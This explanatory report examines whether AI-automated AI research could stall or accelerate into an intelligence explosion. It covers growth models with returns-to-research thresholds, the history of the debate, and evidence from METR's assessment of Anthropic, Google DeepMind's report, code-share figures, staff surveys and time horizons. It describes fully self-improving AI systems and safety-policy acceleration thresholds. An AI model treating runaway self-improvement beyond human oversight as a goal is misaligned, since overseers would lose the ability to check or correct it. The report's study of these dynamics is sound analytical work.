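# Could AI-driven AI research stall, leaving only wider use of language models?

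## What is the AI research feedback loop, and what would count as a stall?

In the AI research feedback loop, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then take on more of the next round of research. For most of the field's history, people did all of this work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that develop them, which was not the case even a year earlier. Many people expect the loop to speed up AI progress sharply, perhaps producing years of advances in months.

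In a stall, by contrast, the loop may continue but does not sustain any acceleration by itself. Progress either stops or continues only as fast as added computing power and human effort allow. Meanwhile, language models, the text-trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, would keep spreading into new uses.

### One turn of the loop

A language model is a very large set of numbers, and training is the process that sets them. Computers run the model on huge amounts of text and other data, adjusting the numbers after each pass to improve the output. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a customer or write a program. Training, inference and the experiments researchers use to decide what to change all need computing power (often just "compute"), which in practice means specialised chips in data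 centres. A company has to split its chips among the three.

Suppose the company now wants a better model. Someone sets a goal, such as reaching the same quality with less training. An agent, which is a model that can use tools to edit files and launch jobs by itself, writes the code for a change and trains a small test model with it. The agent compares the result with an unchanged version, drops what failed and proposes another variant. Changes that look good are tested again at a larger scale, because a change that helps a small model may not help a big one. Those that still work go into the next full training run. That run produces a new model, which the staff use for the same research, often before the public can use it. If the new model is a better researcher than the old one, the next round of research goes faster or gets further.

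Anthropic, which makes Claude, tests it on a small version of the middle part of this process. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and asked for the fastest version that still passes a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Favaro and Clark warn against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The test also leaves out the start and end of the loop, since a person chose the goal and the work didn't produce a new Claude.

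Those missing ends matter because AI research involves more than one kind of work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work between the two main jobs at AI companies. Research engineers write and debug code, keep experiments from crashing, look for efficiency gains and assemble datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas should get compute. So far, AI has helped most with the engineering.

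Each turn of the loop produces software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods that yield more capability from the same hardware. One way to measure it is to track how much training it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a halving about every nine months, and most of the fall came while people did nearly all the research.

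AI can also help design better chips, but new chips need factories and data centres that take years to build. A software improvement can go back into the research almost at once, so most discussion of the loop, including that of Chan and colleagues, concentrates on software. They describe better AI systems as a larger, faster and more skilled research workforce, which then builds still better systems. They estimate that if AI reached the level of expert researchers at today's running costs, the chips of a single leading company could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

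Even a loop that feeds back "almost at once" takes some time to complete. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time for one trip round the loop its generation time and argues that modellers have neglected it. If each generation takes at least three months, there can be at most four gains a year, however large each one is.

### Four outcomes that people confuse

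The loop could lead to at least four different places.

In a plateau, capabilities stop improving, so next year's model is no better at research than this year's. Existing models still spread through the economy, and people still find new uses for them.

In input-paced progress, models keep improving because companies keep adding chips and people. Progress may be fast while the money lasts. But if a company stopped adding chips and people, improvement would dwindle, even with AI assistance.

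In human-directed automation, AI systems do most of the research work while people choose the problems and judge the results. Research moves much faster than it would without AI.

In self-sustaining acceleration, progress keeps speeding up even though nobody adds a researcher or a chip.

A plateau and input-paced progress both count as stalls. Observers are more likely to miss input-paced progress, because new models would keep arriving and each would outperform the last.

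Human-directed automation is harder to classify because a speed-up can be mistaken for an acceleration. AI can speed up research greatly without the feedback loop ever sustaining itself. A laboratory might find ten improvements a year, each worth the same percentage gain, then adopt AI agents and find thirty the next year. If it keeps finding thirty a year, its progress is fast but steady. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those thirty improvements must produce a model good enough to find more than thirty the following year with the same people and chips, and so on each year after. If good ideas run short and the count falls to twenty-five and then twenty, the loop has fizzled, even though the laboratory is still twice as productive as it was at the start.

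In a June 2025 blog post covered by Fortune (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that scientists were already telling the company that AI made them two or three times more productive. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", as distinct from an AI system that updates its own code with no help. This distinction separates partial automation from full automation (the point at which AI can do every task in AI research and development without people). Reaching full automation would not settle whether the acceleration continues.

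Experts at the Georgetown workshop kept talking past each other on this question, and Toner and colleagues attributed this to the experts' different pictures of automation. In the first, AI takes over a growing share of the work, the productivity boost climbs from 20% to tenfold to a thousandfold, and each obstacle is overcome soon after it appears. In the second, AI's share of the work also grows, but the research yields too little to drive further gains, and capabilities level off early. Others had in mind Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit the speed of the whole. If AI made nine tenths of the work instantaneous, the whole would go only ten times as fast. Still others expected research to keep needing new kinds of contributions that only people can make, so progress might be very rapid with people still at the centre of it. The first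 two pictures look the same for some time, because a rising share of AI-written code, or even of AI-run experiments, fits both.

### Anthropic's three futures

Favaro and Clark divide the possibilities into three, and their essay has become a common reference point for the debate.

In the first future Favaro and Clark describe, "The trend stalls, but today's AI capabilities are widely diffused." The exponential curves of recent years turn out to be S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. One possible reason is that scaling up computing power and data cannot produce the judgement of a great researcher. Further progress would then require a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the model design that all leading systems now use. The supply chain could also limit progress, if chip factories, electricity grids or the links between chips cannot grow fast enough. Favaro and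 Clark also allow for an outside shock to the supply of chips or power, and for some barrier that nobody has thought of. They include this future for completeness and do not think it likely.

In the second future, companies' efficiency gains keep compounding. AI does most of the development work, while people still set directions and evaluate results. Favaro and Clark think this is probably where things are heading, and they expect Amdahl's law to apply, meaning that the steps that don't speed up will limit the overall pace. Anthropic has already run into this, as Claude produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

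The third future is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would design and build their own successors. People would move mostly to oversight and checking.

These three futures do not line up exactly with the four outcomes above. The first covers both kinds of stall, since a ceiling on what models can learn would produce a plateau and a shortage of chips would produce input-paced progress. The third could be either a self-sustaining loop or a stall. Favaro and Clark write that the pace of progress would then depend entirely on the availability of compute, or on how fast the AI systems find new efficiencies. If the systems find efficiencies at an increasing rate, the loop sustains itself. If they stop finding them and only new chips bring progress, research has stalled even though it is fully automated.

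### Definitions

The term "recursive self-improvement" does not distinguish these cases well, because writers disagree about what it covers. Favaro and Clark reserve it for systems that build their successors autonomously. Ord applies it to everything from research done almost entirely by people to research done without them, including loops that quickly die out.

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, avoid the phrase and instead define self-sustaining acceleration, which occurs when AI systems are enough to accelerate progress in AI capabilities "without any growth in exogenous inputs" such as human labour and training compute. A laboratory could keep all its researchers and still meet this definition, as long as it did not need to hire more. Human-directed automation could therefore qualify in principle, if the people directing it never limited progress.

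The definition comes with a test. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute that it takes to train a model to a given level. Now raise A by 1% and ask by what percentage the flow of new improvements rises. Call that percentage E. Economists call such a ratio an elasticity, and in the simplest version of the model with AI in it, E has two parts:

E = s + (c × d)

Here s is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, with the researchers held fixed. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, s is well below 1 because the easy discoveries come first. The term c is the percentage by which capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, and d is the percentage by which research output rises when capabilities rise by 1%. Their product, c × d, represents the AI research loop itself, so a low value of either weakens the loop. Models might get much more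 capable and still add little to research if, for instance, there were no spare chips to test their ideas on.

When E is above 1, the growth rate rises as A grows, and the acceleration sustains itself. When E is exactly 1, growth is steady and exponential. When E is below 1, each gain leads to a smaller proportional gain, and growth slows unless someone adds people or chips. For example, suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If E is 0.5, the next three doublings take about 1.4, 2 and 2.8 years. If E is 1.5, they take about 8.5, 6 and 4 months. Much of the literature uses a closely related number, the returns to research effort, or r, which has the same threshold of 1.

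Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that E is below 1 in 2026, though the loop appears to be strengthening. E could exceed 1 for a year or two, accelerating research, and then drop and cause a stall as some input ran short. The acceleration could also remain narrow, if models became far better at optimising the measures that AI researchers use but hardly better at anything else.

"Intelligence explosion" has a strict meaning and a loose one. Cunningham and colleagues use the strict one, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. This happens in the example with E at 1.5, where the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into about three and a half years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this of a real system, as opposed to a model that stops matching reality before it reaches infinity. He also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without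 reaching infinity in finite time, as happens when the rate of improvement is proportional to A multiplied by its own logarithm. Chan and colleagues use the term more loosely, for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. The looser meaning is more useful for the question of a stall, because a loop could get through a decade's research in a few months and then level off, and this would matter to the people living through it whether or not capabilities had ever been heading towards infinity.

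### Where the idea and the doubts came from

The statistician I. J. Good made an early version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, including the design of machines. It could therefore design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, sharpened the argument in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), during a long online debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He compared the loop to reinvesting the interest on a bond, which turns linear growth into exponential growth. Human researchers had been improving computers exponentially while their own brains stayed the same, and Yudkowsky thought it would be odd if the curve kept its shape once the improving computers did the research.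 He argued that such a process should either "peter out rapidly", which would be a stall, or "go FOOM", by which he meant a leap far beyond human ability within weeks or hours. Anything in between would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he thought unlikely. "Takeoff" has since become the usual word for the passage from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. One reader objected under the post that the growth rate in the reinvestment equation can take any value, so intermediate speeds are possible too. Developments so far fit the reader's view better, since AI is doing a growing share of AI research at a pace that people can still follow. However, Yudkowsky had in mind a program rewriting its own way of thinking, which has not yet been tested.

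The doubters mostly disputed Good's "unquestionably". In 2017 François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". According to its summary, reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, a brain is one part of a larger system of body, surroundings and culture, and the surroundings are the present bottleneck. Chollet did not deny the loop. In an interview clip, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he called recursive improvement real but said that speeding up one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His best example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed all human play without studying a human game. This shows that existing culture need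 not limit a program, but Go, unlike AI research, has fixed rules and a clear winner. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) argued mathematically that if designing machines has the diminishing returns of chess, so that the rate of improvement grows only with the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence rises barely faster than a straight line. Steve Newman, a software engineer who later helped to draft the Georgetown report, used a business example in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023). A manufacturer spends $5 million on research to make a $10 million process 3% cheaper, which saves $300,000 a year, so the firm needs more than sixteen years to recover its money. Newman also expected AI to have a minimal effect on AI research in the near term. That forecast has held up poorly, since Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that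 Anthropic merges, but his main point, that a feedback loop can be positive and still too weak to sustain itself, does not depend on it.

### What could cause a stall

The possible causes of a stall overlap a good deal. Improvements may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. There may be too few chips to train new models, run the AI researchers or test their ideas, and adding chips takes electricity, factories and money. Some steps, especially long training runs, take time however clever the researcher is. Useful data may run out, especially once models surpass the people whose work they learned from. Research judgement, which means choosing which problems and results deserve effort, may be hard to automate, and so may work whose quality is hard to check. People would then be the slowest part of the process. Newman adds that intelligence itself may become harder to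 increase much beyond the human level, as the number of facts and connections to keep in mind grows. Finally, governments or the companies themselves may decide to hold the loop back.

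## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

At Anthropic, AI has probably helped to double the pace at which new models improve. Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI writes most of its production code. Both findings date from autumn 2026 and rest on the same kind of measurement, so either the companies differ or the measurement is less reliable than it seems.

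### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The Anthropic figure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary by Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no money for the work but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

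METR had access that outsiders rarely get. It had scores for models that Anthropic had not released, could ask researchers what the internal numbers meant, and knew when each model had become available to most of the staff. That date matters because a model can start helping with research before the public hears of it, and some models are never released. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and worked only from records and interviews.

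Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Well-specified tasks have an exact goal and a result that someone can grade. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Press coverage tended to leave out the restriction to well-specified tasks. For example, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

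Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August the company reported publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report, which gave a less certain estimate. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report.

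The difference between "just under two" and "about two" matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that the policy defines acceleration as dramatic when overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

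### How a capability index works

The public part of METR's case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score designed by the research group Epoch AI. Single benchmarks are bad at measuring pace because models soon score near the maximum, and after that even a much better model gets nearly the same score as its predecessor. Scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in real software, rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Anthropic's June essay gives fifteen months for a similar rise on a test of reproducing published research.

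An index joins many benchmarks, easy and hard, into one scale. The usual method is an item response model, which works out two sets of numbers together: a strength for each AI model and a difficulty for each test. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research that adapts Epoch's index, uses a version in which a model passes half the time when its strength equals the difficulty of the task. In its simplest form the chance of passing is

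P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(strength − difficulty)/10))

A model 10 points above a task passes it about 73% of the time, and one 20 points above passes about 88% of the time. The fitting procedure estimates the model strengths and task difficulties that best explain all the results together. It can compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026 even if they were given different tests, as long as results from other models link the two sets.

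The level of such a score means little by itself because the zero point is arbitrary. *FrontierCS 2*, for example, sets it at Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. The slope of a line fitted to models' scores by date is more useful. It gives the number of points gained per year, and the ratio between two slopes does not depend on where the zero is or how large a point is. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends this procedure for company safety rules and adds that the baseline period must stay fixed. If the baseline kept moving forward, a continuous acceleration would raise it too and might never show up as a break in the trend.

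In METR's main analysis, AECI scores climbed 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic made roughly as much progress in the last year as it previously would have in two.

The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. According to Brinsa, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A ratio of slopes also assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point near the bottom, but the size of a point depends on the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Other reasonable assumptions lengthen or shorten the upper part of the scale, where the newest models are. Under these alternatives, most of which fitted the data about equally well, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Models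 are also approaching the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, which leaves fewer hard tests to calibrate the top of the scale.

METR also calculated the estimate with models from all developers included, and it fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean the company started from a higher point and has accelerated less. Or other companies may tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison misleading. The published data do not show which explanation is right.

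### A faster pace or a single jump?

Anthropic's scores could also have risen quickly because of one unusually good model. Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026, belongs to a family of larger models than the Opus line before it. A bigger model can raise the scores once without research speeding up, after which they go back to rising at their old rate.

Scores from public models alone make it hard to rule out a step up at Mythos with an unchanged rate of improvement otherwise. In Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this but argues that the unreleased models do rule it out. Those models continued to score above the old trend after the step. A document Anthropic published with an earlier model put the estimated acceleration at about 1.7, and adding the most recent unreleased models raised it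 to about 1.9.

Some of the rise may still be a one-time jump. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matches the data quite well. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and takes each pair to be different stages of the same underlying model. If so, the new slope is based on fewer separate models than there are dots on the graph. Anthropic may also have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison.

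On the public evidence alone, a speedup of about 1.5x is as defensible as 2x. METR's main fit compares two straight lines, so it can show that the pace increased after October 2025, but not whether it is still increasing, as a self-sustaining loop would require.

### Evidence that readers cannot check

METR had evidence beyond the index, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material includes measures of intermediate steps in model development, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the redactions for the same reason but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He agreed that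 AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together. The evidence still persuaded most of a careful team that the answer was nearer 2 than 1.4, but readers have to take that judgement largely on trust.

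METR disclosed the pressures on its independence. One team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. All this gives little reason to doubt the figure of two, since METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, but it does mean that nobody else can repeat the exercise.

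### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

A company can also speed up by hiring more people or buying more chips. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. Hiring is harder to rule out. One researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

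METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the other factors alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times its old level. But the 80% is a subjective estimate, and most of the evidence behind it is redacted.

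The interviews at least show how AI speeds up research. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. In this example, AI is helping people do research. Bot Mutiny reports that AI did not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

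### Google's steady line

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. The technology site Decrypt reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon, its newest model at the time, scored above the trend, but Google put that down to more compute and more investment by the organisation.

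By late November the lab's message had changed. In an interview that The News International covered on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in the loose sense of AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

These two statements can both be true. If each year's improvements take more work to find than the last year's, a company would need more and more research labour just to keep its index rising at the same rate. AI could supply most of the extra labour and be a major factor in every gain while the line on the graph stayed straight. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing the weeks since the October report, or speaking more loosely in an interview than he would in a technical document.

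The comparison with Anthropic is harder because each company tracked its own index over time, with different benchmarks and different models in the fit. These differences alone could explain why their results disagree. METR's estimate for Anthropic fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers' models were included, and to 1.1 under the least favourable assumption about task difficulty. If Anthropic had used the method that gave 1.1, it might well have also reported no significant speed-up.

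Google and Anthropic each had a recent model above the company's old trend, but the explanations differed. Google attributed its model's score to compute. METR rejected faster compute growth as the explanation at Anthropic, and had several later, unreleased models to show that the rise continued. Google's October finding relies on the interpretation of one recent model, as the argument about Anthropic did when Mythos Preview was the only model above the trend.

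Their figures on human involvement don't show how much AI is speeding up research either. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research and development AI performs, and reports that the share of work AI does with only high-level supervision has risen from 1% to 26%. Google reports that 12% of code changes involve no human steering or contribution. But Google's definition of steering might well include high-level supervision, and a code change is much smaller than a piece of research.

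Anthropic may be ahead in using AI for research, but the published numbers are not enough to establish this. Someone would have to score both companies' models on the same index, including unreleased models, and date each model from when staff first used it.

OpenAI published its own account, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, in September 2026. Mowshowitz considers METR's finding consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying about themselves. The companies' agreement adds a little support, but both have the same reasons to present their tools as powerful.

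### Lines of code

The most quoted figures on AI's role in AI research are about code. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that passed review and was merged into the company's main codebase. By May 2026, its share had passed 80%. Anthropic's leaders have put it at 90% or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code.

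The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 and reached 8 times its 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code without accounting for its quality.

When code takes less effort to write, people also choose to build different things. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but without Claude nobody would have spent four years on them, because they were worth less to the company than that much of an engineer's time. Counting them as four years of work therefore overstates the uplift.

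Code, however valuable, is only one part of research, since a finished program may still have to wait for chips or for someone to decide that the experiment is worth running. In METR's *Notes* (2026), Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code still implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. That estimate depends heavily on how far code can substitute for the other work. Google is the clearest counterexample to inferring progress from code, because AI writes most of its production code but its index rose no faster.

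Anthropic's training-code test, in which the speedup rose from about 3 times to about 52 times, avoids some of these problems. The task and the checks stay the same for every model, so the comparison between models is fair. But the test is narrow. Unlike in real training runs, Claude gets immediate feedback on whether an attempt worked, and the test model is small enough for Claude to try many times.

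Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code sessions succeed. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This measure is closer to real work than the training-code test is. But another copy of Claude judges the sessions, and the mix of problems changes as people learn what to ask for. Neither this rate nor the 26% figure for lightly supervised work measures how important the work was. If the other 74% of the work includes decisions that hold up everything else, the speed of research could still depend on people.

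### Surveys

Staff surveys give the highest estimates. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much output with Mythos Preview as with no AI. By October, employees voting with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls put the average speed-up from the company's most capable internal model at about 12 times. METR treated the October polls as very loose evidence.

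There are good reasons to discount such answers. Respondents have to estimate how much they would have produced on the same projects without AI, and few of them have worked that way recently. They may remember the tasks where AI helped most and forget the hours spent in meetings or waiting for results. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. METR had also found in its own research that it was difficult to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted one missing answer as a no.

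"Four times as productive" is a stronger claim than it sounds. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one straightforward meaning. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its present situation and one in which nobody had any AI but every technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The post calls it very unlikely that Claude was helping the company that much. Anthropic also expected the true uplift in March to be somewhat lower than the survey's figure.

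An experiment would be better than a survey, and METR has tried two. In the first, which used data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source programmers took about 20% longer when they used AI tools. The tools have since improved so much that this result is weak evidence about the present. The second began in August 2025 with more people and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more and more programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who benefit most stay away, the measured speed-up comes out too low. Lower pay also changed the mix of participants, and it was hard to measure how long a task took when someone ran several AI agents at once. Overall, this experiment probably understated the speed-up, whereas surveys probably exaggerate it.

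Staff feel 12 times faster, while the models improve only twice as fast. Exaggeration explains part of this gap, but Cotra argues in three steps that we should expect a large one.

Capabilities grow through software progress and added training compute. If each had contributed half of the growth and only software sped up, software progress would have to become three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra's assumptions give a factor of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because it is uncertain how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

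Software progress in turn needs both researchers and chips for their experiments. If the two matter equally, and the supply of chips grows no faster than before, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of research labour. Making it 2 to 3 times as fast would take 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. This brings Cotra's estimate to roughly 10, close to the 12 in the Slack polls.

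The match is less impressive than it looks, because Cotra calls her figure very uncertain and the second step is sensitive to the weights. If labour counted for two thirds and chips for one third, the required uplift at that step would be about 3 to 5 instead of 4 to 9. Still, the uplift to a researcher's work is a different quantity from the speed-up of AI progress, and will normally be much larger. An uplift of 12 times therefore does not mean that models will improve 12 times as fast.

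### Time horizons

METR can calculate its best-known measure, a model's time horizon, without inside access to an AI company. It times people with the right skills on a set of mostly software tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the task length, in skilled-human working time, at which its success rate falls to 50%.

The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), reports that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them. They are also getting better at work that is hard to score. METR needed the new tasks because leading models could complete all but a few of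 the old ones by May 2026, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes.

Steady doubling is exponential growth, so a long time horizon does not by itself mean that progress has sped up. Progress speeds up only if the doubling time shrinks. To check for this, Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon, which turns steady doubling into a straight line, and then slopes can be compared as they are for a capability index.

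The result depends heavily on the baseline. A doubling time of 3.6 months is almost exactly twice as fast as the long-run trend of seven months, which seems to confirm METR's figure for Anthropic, but that trend was already giving way to a faster one during METR's baseline period. According to Anthropic's essay, Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do twelve-hour tasks a year after that. Task length therefore doubled about four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the series leaves out the newest unreleased models, but these figures show no sign of the doubled pace that METR found with AECI.

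A time horizon also covers a limited kind of work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique that reanalyses METR's data, stresses that the measure describes ability at software tasks and depends on the particular set of tasks used. Success on such tasks often means passing an automatic check, and work can pass without being useful. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench. A 27-hour time horizon also means failing about half the time on tasks of that length, so a researcher who hands over a day's work may have to spend a good part of another day checking whether it was done correctly.

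## Do improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them?

Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so a company needs increasing research capacity to keep improving at the same pace. In the AI research loop, the improvements provide that extra capacity, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers or smarter ones. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on whether research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

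*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, gives a simple example in which an AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two copies. The next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, which the two copies write in three months. The doubling after that takes eighteen papers, which keeps four copies busy for four and a half months. Because each doubling takes longer than the last, progress slows even as the number of copies grows.

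If the second doubling takes three papers instead of six, the work has still become harder, but the two copies finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. Progress keeps the same pace if each doubling of efficiency takes exactly twice as much research as the one before, because there are also twice as many researchers to do it. It slows only if the research needed more than doubles each time. Ideas can therefore get harder to find year after year without causing a stall.

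### The growth model

Economists write this race as an equation, which Chan and colleagues apply to AI in the supplement to their paper:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is effective research labour, which counts both people and AI systems, weighted by how much research they can do.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the speed, because they partly repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same team adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage improvement shrinks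 as the total grows.

Under full automation, E depends on A. Suppose better software reduces the computing power needed to run a model. Doubling A then halves the computing power each AI researcher needs, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers and E doubles. E therefore equals A multiplied by a constant, k. Software improvements can also reduce the computing power needed to train a model, in which case the company gets a more capable researcher instead of more researchers. Chan and colleagues treat this case the same way, but only by assuming that research ability rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they call potentially questionable.

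Putting kA in place of E gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another constant, k^λ. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software gets better. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls. The returns to research effort, r, is the ratio λ/β, so the loop accelerates only if r is above 1. In plain terms, r is the number of times software quality doubles each time the total amount of research doubles.

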